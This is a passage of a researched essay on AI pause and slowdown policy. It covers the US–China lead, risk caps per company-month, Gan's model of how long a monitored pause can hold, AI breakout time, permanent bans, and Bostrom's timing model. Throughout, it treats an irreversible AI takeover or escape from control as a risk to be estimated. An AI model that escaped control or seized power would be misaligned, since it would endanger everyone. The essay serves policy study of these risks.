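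A company can withdraw access it granted voluntarily, perhaps just when an audit would stop an important training run. Mowshowitz's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* says that by December evaluators were being let in, but without the full employee-like access the companies had promised. Bank examiners don't have this problem because the law gives them access.

The largest obstacle in 2026 was President Donald Trump. According to TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for 'Pacing The Frontier'*, he ruled out a slowdown because it would let China catch up, and said that "whoever wins AI, wins". Democrats then won the November midterm elections. Rob Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, thinks an AI bill could probably get the 60 Senate votes it needs to reach a final vote. Overriding a veto takes 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House. With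 56 Democratic senators and about 250 Democratic representatives, supporters would need at least 11 Republican senators and about 40 Republican representatives, even if every Democrat voted in favour.

Wiblin thinks that would be hard at current levels of concern. He sees better prospects for narrower measures, such as requiring companies to protect their models from theft before they train more powerful ones. A president who supports a slowdown may not take office before January 2029, so for the next two years setup time depends more on whether something frightens Trump or enough Republican senators than on how long it takes to write a rule.

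### How much time America can spend

The AI Futures Project estimates that America leads China by about four to eight months. It estimates that China would take about a year to catch up if American companies halted, because Chinese companies make much of their progress by training on the outputs of American models and using American algorithms, and they would have less and less to copy. China would then be advancing at between a third and two-thirds of the present pace.

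MIRI's treaty team estimated a catch-up time of only about six months, roughly what one would expect if China kept its present pace. *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, published in December 2026 by ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and politics, supports a longer catch-up time. It puts China six to seven months behind and estimates that the gap would be 13 to 14 months if Chinese companies couldn't follow American ones so closely.

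Much of that estimate comes from the Institute for Progress. The top American laboratories have about sixteen times as much AI compute as the Chinese ones. Judging by past experience, that should give them a lead of about 13 months. The institute estimates that the Chinese laboratories make up half of that lead by copying, though it had little evidence for this. Sixteen is four doublings, so on these figures each halving of compute sets a laboratory back a little over three months. An American company that cut its research compute to a fifth would fall back by seven or eight months. That is a large part of the lead, but less than one might expect from an 80 per cent cut.

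Even a year may be an overestimate. If American companies stopped, their existing models would remain available, and Chinese companies could keep learning from them until they had almost caught up. American companies are trying to prevent this copying. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that its new safeguards have cut the amount of data copiers collect by 90 to 99 per cent, but it expects the copiers to find ways around them.

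Slowing down instead of halting spreads the same total delay over a longer period. Suppose the lead is six months, and half of China's progress depends on new American work. If the United States halts, China continues at half speed and catches up in twelve months. If the United States only halves its pace, China slows to three-quarters speed and catches up in twenty-four months. In those two years American companies make one year's worth of progress, so they end up twelve months behind where they would have been, the same delay as under a halt. A government that wanted to keep two months of the lead could delay its companies by only eight months.

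On this estimate, a US slowdown alone could just about provide the first year of Amodei's "extra year or two". The second year would have to come from a larger lead or from China slowing down too. Amodei supports tighter controls on chip exports, which could enlarge the lead, and his third step is coordination with China.

The specific measures he has proposed since would use only part of the year. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he suggested a shorter version of the nine-month rule. Legislation would require a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a significantly more capable model could help build its successors, and an agency could then extend the wait. Lifland reports that in his team's model this would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. Those figures assume that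 the rule began in January 2027 and covered every small improvement. The 14-day wait that Anthropic adopted as an experiment would delay the same milestones by about two and four weeks respectively if the company kept it throughout takeoff. All these estimates are medians from a very uncertain model, but even the largest is less than half of the year that the AI Futures Project thinks is available.

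China may not follow the American example. The AI Futures Project hopes it will, since China too has reasons to fear losing control of AI. In its first public response, Beijing dismissed the calls for a slowdown as "fearmongering" from a Cold War playbook, though this came after an essay in which Amodei had called a Chinese lead a grave danger to the world. If China kept going, the team proposes that the United States speed up again before it loses the lead. Like a surgical pause, this plan depends on knowing how far behind China is.

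Racing may not protect the lead either. The AI Futures Project notes that American companies are far from able to protect their models from a determined state, so China might steal a superhuman AI soon after an American company built one. If a slowdown gave the companies time to improve their security, the United States could end up further ahead when it mattered.

### One per cent a month

The AI Futures Project gives an example of how a cap on risk might work. It supposes that takeoff at full speed lasts 18 months, starting with the Automated Coder, its name for AI that fully automates software engineering, and ending with AI that beats top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. It also supposes a 75 per cent chance of an irreversible AI takeover in that time. In the example, the government could cut this risk to about 40 per cent with good assessments and limits and stay ahead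 of China. The team says a 40 per cent risk works out at roughly 1 per cent per company per month for three leading companies.

Dividing 40 per cent by the number of months and companies gives the wrong answer, because a takeover can only happen once. The usual method is to convert the total risk R into a cumulative hazard H, which can be added up over months and companies:

H = −ln(1 − R)

A 40 per cent risk corresponds to a total hazard of 0.51. Three companies working for 18 months make 54 company-months, so the hazard is about 0.95 per cent per company-month. That matches the team's figure, but only if takeoff still lasts 18 months. If the slowdown adds the year that the American lead allows, takeoff lasts 30 months and the same hazard is spread over 90 company-months.

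| Total risk of a takeover | Cumulative hazard | Per company per month over 18 months | Per company per month over 30 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 1.39 | 2.6% | 1.5% |
| 40% | 0.51 | 0.95% | 0.57% |

A government that set the cap at 1 per cent a month and then stretched takeoff to 30 months would accept a total risk of about 60 per cent if companies used their full allowance. Most of the benefit would be lost even though every company had obeyed the rule. The cap therefore has to come down whenever takeoff gets longer. It also has to come down whenever another company joins in. With six companies instead of three, each could run a risk of only about 0.47 per cent a month over 18 months.

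The inputs are all judgements, which the team offers only as examples. The 75 per cent matches Lifland's estimate for companies racing at nearly full speed. The 40 per cent is more optimistic than his 60 per cent for a leading company that uses part of its lead to work on safety, so the team is assuming that the assessors do their job well. The team also treats the risk as constant in the calculation, although it expects the risk to be lower early in takeoff and higher later, and would set the monthly caps accordingly.

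It isn't clear that anyone could tell a monthly risk of 0.57 per cent from one of 0.95 per cent. The evaluation group METR has published a risk report on the leading companies, but it doesn't include the numerical estimates that a cap on monthly risk would need. For comparison, American aviation rules allow a one-in-a-billion chance of a catastrophic failure per flight-hour. The AI Futures Project calls its own threshold "enormously high", but thinks companies might still find it extremely difficult to meet.

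### When to start

In August, the AI Futures Project was confident that aggressive slowing should begin at roughly the Automated Coder milestone, which it describes as the point where a company would rather fire all its human software engineers than give up AI. As with a surgical pause, a month's delay should be worth more at that point than earlier. Team members' median dates for the milestone range from 2027 to 2030.

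Some of them thought starting the slowdown immediately would clearly be good, while others thought it would make little difference or be slightly good. They disagreed partly because they expected the Automated Coder milestone at different times. If it would otherwise arrive in 2029 and the United States used up its year of delay in 2026 and 2027, AI would automate coding in 2030. By then China would have caught up, and the United States would have no time left to slow the takeoff itself. If the milestone is due in early 2027, starting now is almost the same policy as waiting for it.

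Waiting is also risky, because the government may change its mind, or people may still be arguing about whether AI has reached the milestone when it passes more dangerous ones. Six months of argument would use up a third of an 18-month takeoff. Slowing down early would also set a precedent and give officials some practice. The whole team therefore wanted to try a moderate slowdown immediately, starting with a safety share of 5 to 20 per cent, which would use up very little of the lead.

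By December, Lifland was writing that the best course was to pause AI research and development as soon as possible. He didn't expect a year or two to be enough to learn how to align superintelligence, so the pause would mainly serve to show China that the United States was serious and to gain time to negotiate Plan A or Plan S. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, American companies would resume as slowly as they could without losing. Amodei had just called pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first.

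The AI Futures Project estimates that the talks could last about a year before China caught up. If they failed after eight months, only about four months would remain to slow the takeoff.

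## A model of how long a US–China pause can hold

If the talks succeed and both countries stop, each still has to worry that the other will start again in secret. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, built a mathematical model of this problem in *Agreements Have a Clock*, a November 2026 working paper. The paper's main test case is the five-year pause in Plan A. In the model, such a pause gets harder to maintain with each month that passes, even if neither country cheats.

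The pause becomes harder to hold as chips accumulate. Both countries stop improving their AI, but their computing power keeps doubling every six months, so after two years they have sixteen times as much. A country that secretly restarts then will advance much faster than it could have on the first day, leaving the other less time to notice and react. Critics of the 2023 letter also worried about this build-up, or overhang, but mainly about its effects after a pause ended.

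A breakout occurs when a country that has promised to pause AI development secretly restarts it. The response window is the time the other country has to discover the breakout and restart its own development before the cheating country overtakes it.

### How a follower catches up

The model has a leader and a follower six months behind. The first equation is for compute, K, after t months:

K(t) = K₀ × 2^(t/6)

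K₀ is the amount at the start. The second equation gives the speed at which the leader's AI improves:

speed = φ(F) × √(xK)

F measures capability, from 0 at the Automated Coder to 1 at AI that beats top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The share of compute that goes to research is x. Speed grows with the square root of research compute, so four times the compute only doubles the speed. The factor φ(F) represents how much AI helps its own developers, and it grows tenfold between the two milestones. At full speed, the leader takes 18 months to go from F = 0 to F = 1, with about 15 of them spent on the first half.

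The follower has two ways to advance:

follower's speed = own research + δ × (F − F_B)

F_B is the follower's capability, so the bracket is the gap between the two countries. The second term is diffusion, the spread of methods from the leader to the follower. Each month diffusion closes a fixed fraction of the remaining gap, about 10.6 per cent in the main example.

Diffusion therefore slows down as the follower gets closer. Suppose, for simplicity, that the follower's own research runs at a constant speed. The gap is six months of progress, and the follower has been keeping pace with the leader, with four-fifths of its progress coming from diffusion. When the leader halts, the follower at first covers one month's worth of progress per month, 0.8 from diffusion and 0.2 from its own research. By the time it has closed half the gap, diffusion supplies only 0.4, and just before it draws level,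 almost all its progress comes from its own research, at 0.2. Closing the gap takes about twelve months, instead of the six it would take at the initial pace.

This is why the AI Futures Project's estimate of China's catch-up time is longer than its estimate of the American lead. Nobody has directly measured how much the follower relies on diffusion, and Gan inferred it from those two estimates. In the full model, diffusion accounts for 81 per cent of the follower's initial progress.

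During a pause neither country's capability changes, so diffusion would start at the same speed whenever the breakout came. The follower's own research would start faster after a later breakout, because its compute quadruples and its research speed doubles every year. After a breakout at month 24, research would start four times as fast as after one on the first day. The follower's catch-up time falls from 12 months for a breakout at the start of the pause to 8.61 months for one after a year and 5.74 months for one after two years.

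A rule that works at the start of a pause can therefore fail later. Suppose inspectors will always discover a breakout within ten months. At the start, they would discover it at least two months before the follower could overtake the leader. A year later, the follower would be ahead well before the ten months were up, even though the visible gap in capability hasn't changed.

### What monitoring is worth

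To find out when the two countries would keep such an agreement, Gan gives each outcome a score, the same for both.

| What happens | Score for a country |
|---|---|
| It breaks out and the other does not respond in time | 3.2 |
| Both pause | 2.5 |
| Both race | 1.0 |
| It keeps pausing while the other breaks out | 0.6 |

The scores combine the chance of avoiding a catastrophe, the value of surviving, the value of controlling what comes afterwards, and the cost of development. The chance of a catastrophe is 10 per cent if both countries pause, 20 per cent if one advances and 40 per cent if both race. Without monitoring, the two countries face a prisoner's dilemma. Each prefers a joint pause to a race but would do better still by cheating, so both race.

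Monitoring helps because a country whose cheating is discovered in time ends up in a race and scores 1.0 instead of 3.2. If the chance of timely discovery is p, cheating scores 3.2 − 2.2p on average. Pausing honestly scores 2.5, so cheating is not worthwhile if p is above about 32 per cent.

The shorter the response window, the harder inspectors have to look to reach that 32 per cent. Let m be the intensity of monitoring, meaning the average number of discoveries a month while a breakout is going on, and w the length of the window in months. The chance of discovery within the window is 1 − e^(−mw), which reaches 32 per cent when

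m = 0.383 / w

With a 12-month window, m is 0.032, or one discovery every 31 months on average. Halving the window doubles the monitoring.

Gan assumes that monitoring reduces each country's payoff by 27 × m. A joint pause is worth 1.5 more to each country than a race, so they will cooperate only if the monitoring needed to deter cheating reduces each country's payoff by no more than 1.5. The reduction is exactly 1.5 when the window is 0.383 × 27 / 1.5 = 6.89 months. The table covers the case where the leader can restart immediately, so the window equals the catch-up time.

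| Month of the pause | Compute, relative to the start | Catch-up time (months) | Cost of enough monitoring | Score after paying for it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 12.00 | 0.86 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 2 | 10.25 | 1.01 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 4 | 8.61 | 1.20 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 8 | 7.10 | 1.46 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 16 | 5.74 | 1.80 | 0.70 |

At month 24 the two countries could still monitor each other closely enough to deter violations, but that would leave them with a payoff of 0.70, compared with 1.0 from racing. The catch-up time passes the critical 6.89 months at month 18.9. Until then cooperation is "supportable", meaning each country would join and comply if it expected the other to. They may still race, though. Racing remains a stable outcome throughout, because a country that expects its rival to race should race too.

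### What moves the date

| Change to the main example | Last month in which cooperation is supportable |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |
| Both countries do equal safety research and inspectors check it | 25.5 |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| The follower has as much compute as the leader but is still six months behind | Never |
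| Takeoff at full speed lasts 36 months | 19.1 |

If monitoring cost twice as much, the countries would need a window of almost 14 months, but they have only 12 on the first day. If it cost half as much, 3.45 months would be enough. The calculation stops at month 31.8 of the example's 36-month pause, because a country that started cheating after that could not catch up before the pause ended on schedule. Plan A's pause is meant to last 60 months. If the trend in Gan's figures continued, even monitoring at half the cost would support it for only about three years.

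Equal safety research helps because the follower otherwise learns how to make AI safe only half as fast as the leader. In the simulation, if the follower matches the leader's research, the chance of a catastrophe over a 36-month pause falls from 2.3 to 1.6 per cent. Gan applies the same proportional cut to the 10 per cent risk used in the scores, which raises the score for a joint pause from 2.5 to 2.6. Each country is then less tempted to cheat, and the pause is worth more monitoring. Inspectors would have to check that the safety research was happening, but the pause would still last longer as long as this raised the cost of monitoring by less than about a quarter.

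A pause can't hold as long between closely matched rivals. The follower in the main example depends so heavily on diffusion that its last steps are slow. A follower with the leader's compute would catch up in 4.4 months, and deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring. With the six-month catch-up time that MIRI's treaty team estimated, no agreement would be possible at the standard price of monitoring. At half that price, an agreement could last about eleven months. Someone who wants a long pause therefore has a reason to want China well behind when it starts, but that condition is unlikely to appeal to China.

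The length of takeoff makes almost no difference to the date. When Gan doubles it to 36 months in an appendix, the catch-up time at month 24 is 5.80 months instead of 5.74. The small difference is less surprising given that the appendix keeps the six-month gap and the twelve-month catch-up time. But a slower takeoff changes what the pause achieves. A 36-month joint pause leaves a 10.3 per cent chance of a catastrophe, compared with 2.3 per cent in the main example, and most of that risk comes from the follower, whose safety research is weaker. If both sides' safety research is equal, the chance falls to 1.5 per cent and cooperation remains supportable until the calculation stops at month 31.7.

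### When a pause has to start and how long it has to last

An agreement that can hold for 18.9 months is useful if the safety research takes 18 months, but much less useful if it takes three years. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan 2026), a companion paper, estimates the time needed with nearly the same model of takeoff. It supposes that a government promises both a ceiling on monthly risk, like the one the AI Futures Project suggested, and a deadline. Under the deadline, no stage of AI development may arrive more than twelve months late, because by then a rival that hadn't paused would have caught up.

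The ceiling on risk is 0.0492 a month for the whole industry, or about 1.6 per cent a month for each of three companies. With development at full speed, the risk passes this ceiling in month 13 of the takeoff. It reaches 1.20 a month at the end, which would mean about a 70 per cent chance of a catastrophe if that rate lasted a month.

A pause has to pass three checks to keep both promises:

1. The risk must not have gone above the ceiling before the pause begins.
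2. The risk from AI that already exists must stay below the ceiling while everyone waits.
3. The pause must last long enough for safety research to bring every later stage below the ceiling, and no longer than the lead allows.

If the pause begins at the Automated Coder milestone and companies move their research compute to safety, each month of the pause cuts all later risk by about 17 per cent under the main assumptions. Risk in the last stage of takeoff must fall to about a twenty-fourth of its initial level, which takes 17.2 months. The lead allows only 12 months, so the pause fails the third check.

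Gan also considers a world in which safety research becomes three times as productive by the end of takeoff, but half of what people learn at the beginning no longer applies by then. A pause at the beginning would get none of the productivity gain and half of its findings would stop applying, so it would have to last 35.5 months, almost three times as long as the lead allows. Looser ceilings are easier to meet, as the next table shows for the same world.

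| Ceiling on risk (per month) | Pause needed if it starts at once | When a 12-month pause could start |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0492 | 35.5 months | Never |
| 0.15 | 23.5 months | Months 13.5 to 15.8 |
| 0.30 | 16.0 months | Months 8.5 to 16.7 |
| 0.50 | 10.5 months | Any time before month 17.2 |

With a ceiling of 0.15, a pause before month 13.5 comes too early, because twelve months of safety research at that stage wouldn't be productive enough to protect the final models. After month 15.8, the AI has already exceeded the ceiling. This gives some support to the surgical pause, but the window lasts about ten weeks, and to find it, supporters would need to know in advance how productive safety research would be.

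If the ceiling is ignored, the case for waiting is even weaker. Under the main assumptions, an immediate 12-month pause cuts the chance of a catastrophe from 75 to 15 per cent, and no later start does better. Even if research becomes more productive and early knowledge fades, starting in month 9 instead of immediately lowers the chance only from 30 to 27 per cent.

The calculation in which the pause fails assumes that companies go back to using 5 per cent of their compute for safety when it ends. On the main assumptions, they could instead keep both promises by devoting all their compute to safety for twelve months, then restarting with an eighth on capability and the rest on safety. Customers would get no service for 30 months, which would probably bankrupt most of the companies, though the model doesn't cover bankruptcy.

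The twelve-month limit applies to a country pausing alone. If its rival pauses too, its lead doesn't shrink, and the limit becomes how long the agreement can last. Gan doesn't compare the research time with the length of the agreement, but the 17.2 months of research would just fit within an agreement that lasts 18.9 months. The 35.5 months would not fit at the standard cost of monitoring, but would just fit at half that cost. So how cheap monitoring has to be could depend on how well early safety research carries over to later models, which nobody knows.

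### How far to trust the numbers

Gan calls the examples illustrative, and none of these dates is a forecast. The 18-month takeoff, the 75 per cent risk and the twelve-month catch-up time are judgements by the AI Futures Project. The productivity of safety research is derived from the project's judgement that good regulation could cut the risk from 75 per cent to 40. The six-month gap is better supported. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) cites an Epoch AI finding that Chinese models have trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023.

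The scores aren't based on any data, and the date depends heavily on them. They use risks of 10 and 40 per cent, which are less extreme than those in the rest of the model, where a 36-month joint pause carries a 2.3 per cent risk and a race 80 per cent. If the scores use those figures instead, cooperation can hold only from month 6.1 to month 10.4. Before then, a race would be so dangerous that the leader would rather let a cheating rival get ahead than restart, and the rival knows this, so no amount of monitoring deters it. If the risk of an unpaused takeoff is 25 per cent instead of 75, the threat to restart is believable from the first day, but avoiding a race is worth less and the agreement ends almost immediately.

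Deterrence in this model is also weaker than most governments would accept. At the minimum level of monitoring, a country that cheated would succeed 68 per cent of the time. A 32 per cent chance of discovery would not reassure a government that thinks its rival is reckless or likely to miscalculate. Even if both countries paid the most they were willing to, a breakout on the first day would succeed about half the time. Reducing that chance to 10 per cent would cost each country about 5.2, more than three times what the pause is worth to it.

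The scores count falling behind the cheat as a strategic defeat. But even if the follower broke out on the first day and the leader waited the full 36 months to restart, the leader would still be first to reach AI that beats top human experts, in month 39.6. The follower's early lead would matter only if the follower could do something decisive with weaker AI before then.

The low risks after a joint pause also depend on assuming that, once the pause is over, the first country to complete takeoff somehow ends the danger from the other. With this assumption, a 24-month joint pause leaves about a 7 per cent chance of a catastrophe. If the second country's takeoff stays dangerous, the chance is 79 per cent, a much bigger change than any improvement in monitoring could make.

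The assumption that a secret programme could double its compute every six months may be too pessimistic for a plan like Plan A. That growth would require new chips, which inspectors would track from the factory under Plan A. The number of chips in declared data centres would keep growing, but cheating is most likely to be detected there. If a hidden programme's compute stopped growing, its catch-up time would stop shrinking, and compute growth would no longer limit how long the pause could hold.

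Other omissions make the model too optimistic. It has no separate term for better algorithms, which would let a cheater do more with the same chips. It also assumes that the cost of monitoring stays constant. Otto and Koopmanschap (2026), in *Is a pause enforceable?*, raise the possibility that every policy has a breakdown point, a training-run size below which nobody can enforce it. As dangerous training runs shrank towards that size, monitoring would presumably become more expensive just as the countries needed more of it.

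The model is good at showing which quantities matter. The cost of monitoring, the growth of compute and the time needed to restart all move the date by many months, and governments can influence all three. Knowing the size of the American lead, which gets most of the attention in Washington, does little to help predict how long an agreement could last unless one also knows how the follower has been keeping up.

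### AI breakout time

Nuclear negotiators have for years used a similar measure called breakout time, which is how long a country would need to make enough material for a bomb if it stopped complying. The 2015 agreement with Iran aimed to keep this at a year or more. A proposal for an "AI breakout time", which appeared shortly before the Trump–Xi summit of September 2026, would apply the same principle to an AI pause. Governments would limit AI so that a skilled and well-funded team would need at least two to three years to get from the best permitted AI to dangerous AI. Dangerous AI here includes systems that can fully automate their own improvement or help someone carry out a biological attack.

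A year might be enough for governments to react, but the estimate could easily be wrong because better AI, unlike enriched uranium, speeds up the work on the next system. Governments would still have time if an estimate of three years turned out to be one, but probably not if an estimate of one year turned out to be four months.

Gan's window measures the time until a country that cheats overtakes its rival, while AI breakout time measures the time until anyone has dangerous AI. Breakout time is more useful when two countries are level at the start of a pause. Either can then get ahead on the day it cheats, so Gan's window is zero, but both may still be years from dangerous AI.

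A breakout time shrinks too, if chips keep accumulating. For equal rivals, Gan has an equation that can be adapted to this purpose. If the breakout time is B months when the pause begins, then after d months it is

12 × log₂[1 + (2^(B/12) − 1) × 2^(−d/12)]

| Months since the pause began | Breakout time, if 24 months at first | Breakout time, if 36 months at first |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24 | 36 |
| 12 | 16 | 26 |
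| 24 | 10 | 18 |
| 36 | 6 | 11 |

On these assumptions, a two-year breakout time falls to one year after 19 months, and a three-year breakout time falls to one year after 34 months. The proposal allows for this by making the limit adjustable. If somebody leaked a more efficient training method, for example, governments could delete the most capable permitted model and return to the previous one, or reduce the number of chips that anyone may own. A lower chip limit could also compensate for permitting a more capable model.

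The harder problem is getting to two years at all. The proposal estimates that AI that fully automates its own improvement is only one to two years away at the present pace, and suggests deleting some of the best models, including GPT-6, to gain time. But anyone can download models that are six to eight months behind the best, and no government can take those back. Deletion could therefore add eight months at most, for a total of 18 to 32 months. Each country would also have to believe that the other had deleted its copies, which Barnett considers an unsolved problem. If the total is near 18 months, only tight limits on chips could extend it to two years.

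## Permanent bans and Bostrom's case against long delay

Supporters of the pauses discussed so far all expect development to resume eventually, even if only after decades. Some campaigners, however, want people never to build AI more capable than humans. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, by contrast, argues that a long delay could do people now alive more harm than good, because many would die of diseases that a successful superintelligence might have cured.

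### Giving it up for good

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, argues in *Close the Gates to an Inhuman Future* (2024) that nobody should build general-purpose AI that beats humans at nearly all tasks, "not now, perhaps not ever". He wants an indefinite limit on the compute used to train any one model. He also wants a limit on how fast a model may run, since a company could otherwise get far more work out of a legal model by speeding it up.

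Aguirre uses GPT-4 as his reference point. It took about 10²⁵ operations to train, and he thinks this amount of training may mark the boundary between AI that competes with people and AI that surpasses them. A model like GPT-4 needs roughly 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ operations a second to process text at human speed.

In February 2024 he thought that expert-level and superhuman AI could be as little as a few years away, so the limits had to come soon. MIRI counts about thirty models that had passed 10²⁵ operations by 2025. A government that set the limit at 10²⁵ now would have to withdraw products that people already use.

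Aguirre's case for a ban with no end date relies on his claim that less capable, more transparent systems could provide nearly all the benefits people really want from AI.

Stop AI, a civil resistance group that blockades the entrances of AI companies, goes much further. In an undated proposal, it demands that governments permanently ban smarter-than-human AI and destroy every existing model at or above the level of GPT-4. The proposal would cap training at 10²⁵ operations, then lower the cap to 10¹² to stay ahead of better algorithms. The group compares 10¹² with the IBM computer that won the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011, but the figure it quotes for that machine is a speed, at which the machine would reach the cap in about an eightieth of a second. The cap would therefore outlaw almost every neural network in use. Stop AI says it would rather see infrastructure collapse than humanity go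 extinct.

The group acts as if dangerous AI were a year or two away. It admits this may be wrong, but thinks a ban would do little harm if it came five years too early, while everyone could die if it came one year too late. Its plan for getting the ban doesn't fit this timeline. It hopes to get 3.5 per cent of Americans, about 12 million people, to protest peacefully, and then to turn to China and Russia.

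### What a ten-year pause can do without

A permanent ban has to last much longer than any arms-control treaty has so far. An agreement with a 6.7 per cent risk of collapse each year has an even chance of lasting ten years. For an even chance of lasting a century, it needs an annual risk of 0.7 per cent. Lifland's estimate for Plan A works out at 8 to 10 per cent a year. Any constant risk above zero means the agreement will eventually collapse, so for a ban to be permanent, the risk would have to keep falling as people got used to living under it.

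The technical limits would also have to keep tightening. Lowering the cap from 10²⁵ to 10¹² operations would offset about 27 years of algorithmic progress if algorithms became three times as efficient each year, but only seven years if they became sixty times as efficient each year, which is MIRI's highest estimate.

Supporters of a pause can also promise that it will end once researchers know how to control advanced AI. If a company later presented a design that most experts considered safe, officials could approve it under a pause. A permanent ban would still have to block it, so supporters of a ban need a reason that doesn't depend on the state of safety research. Stop AI argues that no experiment can prove that a superintelligence will stay safe forever. It wants a new federal agency whose members must believe that the problem of controlling AI is impossible to solve. Aguirre leaves more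 room for a change of mind, but he could still say that people don't need the technology.

A permanent ban avoids some of the hardest parts of a pause. Nobody has to finish the safety research by a deadline, and officials don't have to decide which new model is safe enough. They also don't need a plan for restarting development with a large overhang of chips, unless the ban collapses.

### Human cloning

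Aguirre points out that people have declined to develop other technologies, including human cloning, human germ-line engineering and advanced biological weapons. Human cloning is the most encouraging case. After Scottish scientists announced the birth of Dolly, a cloned sheep, in 1997, many countries banned the cloning of people, and nobody has credibly shown that they have cloned a person since. These bans have lasted almost thirty years, about as long as Yudkowsky's lower estimate of how long it would take to make superhuman AI safe. They have held without a worldwide inspection system, mainly because most people find human cloning repellent and few have much to gain from it.

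That last condition doesn't hold for AI, which could bring money and military power. Lawmakers also acted before a cloning industry existed. AI companies already have hundreds of millions of users, so a ban would take away something people use.

The other bans on Aguirre's list have been broken. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that he had helped to create gene-edited babies. A court sent him to prison, and other scientists continued to observe the ban. The ban could survive one violation because the damage was limited to a few children. If a superintelligence escaped its makers' control, nobody might get the chance to punish the violators and restore the ban. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 convention against biological weapons and then ran a huge secret programme for almost two decades. The Soviet case is the more worrying precedent, because superintelligence resembles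 biological weapons more than cloning in its military value.

Cloning shows that a prohibition can last if most people don't want the technology. Supporters of a permanent AI ban would probably have to persuade the public that superintelligence is undesirable as well as dangerous, while AI companies advertise its benefits.

### Bostrom's comparison with surgery

Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) did much to make the danger from AI a serious subject, and he still thinks the danger is large. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom 2026) compares building superintelligence to risky surgery on a patient who will otherwise die. About 170,000 people die every day, and Bostrom believes a superintelligence under human control could cure most diseases and reverse ageing. He considers only the interests of people now alive, which philosophers call a person-affecting approach, and leaves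 future generations for another paper.

His simplest test compares launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it. If p is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy when

(1 − p) × life expectancy with superintelligence > life expectancy without it

Bostrom assumes that people now have an average of 40 years left. If everyone kept the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old for ever, they would live about 1,400 years on average. The test becomes (1 − p) × 1,400 > 40, which is true when p is below about 97 per cent. If superintelligence only raised remaining life expectancy to 60 years, the limit would fall to 33 per cent.

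This is an argument against a permanent ban but not against a pause, because the test doesn't include the option of waiting for the surgery to become safer.

### How long to wait

Bostrom therefore adds safety research, which reduces p over time. A person with a life expectancy of 40 years has about a 1 in 40 chance of dying in any given year. In his model, waiting a little longer is worthwhile as long as

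p × r > (1 − p)/40 − 1/1,400

The left side is the yearly fall in the chance of catastrophe, where r is the rate at which research reduces that chance. The right side is the yearly loss from waiting, which is the chance that someone dies before a launch that would have succeeded, minus a small amount for the year of ordinary life they get in the meantime.

If the risk starts at 50 per cent and falls by a tenth each year, r is about 0.105. The left side is then 5.3 percentage points a year and the right side only 1.2, so waiting is better. After 9.4 years the risk has fallen to 19 per cent and the two sides are equal, so it is time to launch.

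| Yearly fall in risk | Risk at which to launch | Best delay from 20% | From 50% | From 80% | From 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | None | None | None | None |
| 1% | 69% | None | None | 14.3 years | 31.4 years |
| 10% | 19% | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 15.5 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.8 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 2.0 years |

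(Bostrom's own table gives 14.3 years where this one has 31.4, but that appears to be a slip, because his formula gives the longer figure.)

The longest delays are in the middle of the range of research speeds or just below it, because fast research soon makes the launch fairly safe, and if research is extremely slow, people would mostly die waiting for a small improvement. Someone who thinks alignment is hard may therefore favour a very long pause or none at all, depending on how hard they think it is.

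The slower the research, the more the answer depends on how people value their future years. The next table starts from a 50 per cent risk and adds one assumption at a time.

| Assumptions about value | Delay if risk falls 1% a year | 10% a year | 50% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every year of life counts equally | None | 9.4 years | 3.9 years |
| Later years count for less, by 3% a year | 29.1 years | 11.3 years | 3.9 years |
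| Life after superintelligence is also twice as good | None | 6.7 years | 3.2 years |
| Extra years are also worth less to people who already have many | 4.4 years | 8.4 years | 3.6 years |

If safety research is fast, the best delay is three to four years whatever people value, but if it is slow, the same facts about AI can justify launching today or waiting 29 years, depending on what people value. Bostrom has reasonable evidence for the assumption in the last row from studies of how people value longer lives, but nobody has measured how fast safety research reduces the risk.

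The model can even support a permanent ban. If Stop AI is right that no amount of research will help, waiting achieves nothing and the choice is between launching now and never launching. When every year counts equally, never launching is better only if the risk is above 97 per cent. But if each year counts 3 per cent less than the one before, never launching is better if the risk is above about 44 per cent.

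### Quickly to the harbour

These calculations assume that safety research makes steady progress. Bostrom expects the fastest progress just after someone has built a system that could become superintelligent, because researchers can then test that system and use it to help them. In his main examples, the risk falls at 70 per cent a year for the first three and a half months, at 25 per cent a year for the next twelve months, at 5 or 10 per cent a year for the following five years, and at 2 per cent a year after that.

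On these figures, the first 1.3 years cut the risk almost in half. At the 5 per cent rate Bostrom uses for research before the system exists, the same reduction would take nearly 13 years. If the system would normally arrive in ten years and the risk starts at 50 per cent, the best plan in the model is to build it immediately, wait 1.3 years and then launch. Bostrom sums up his advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He allows the system to be built immediately only to find the optimum, and he doubts that anyone could do so in practice.

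This is the surgical pause again, but Bostrom adds a disadvantage to getting there slowly. His advice depends on research reducing the risk fastest at the end. If research on weaker systems reduced it just as quickly, hurrying would not improve safety. Hurrying can also be a mistake when the starting risk is very high. If the system is five years away and the risk starts at 95 per cent, the best plan is to take the full five years and then pause for another five.

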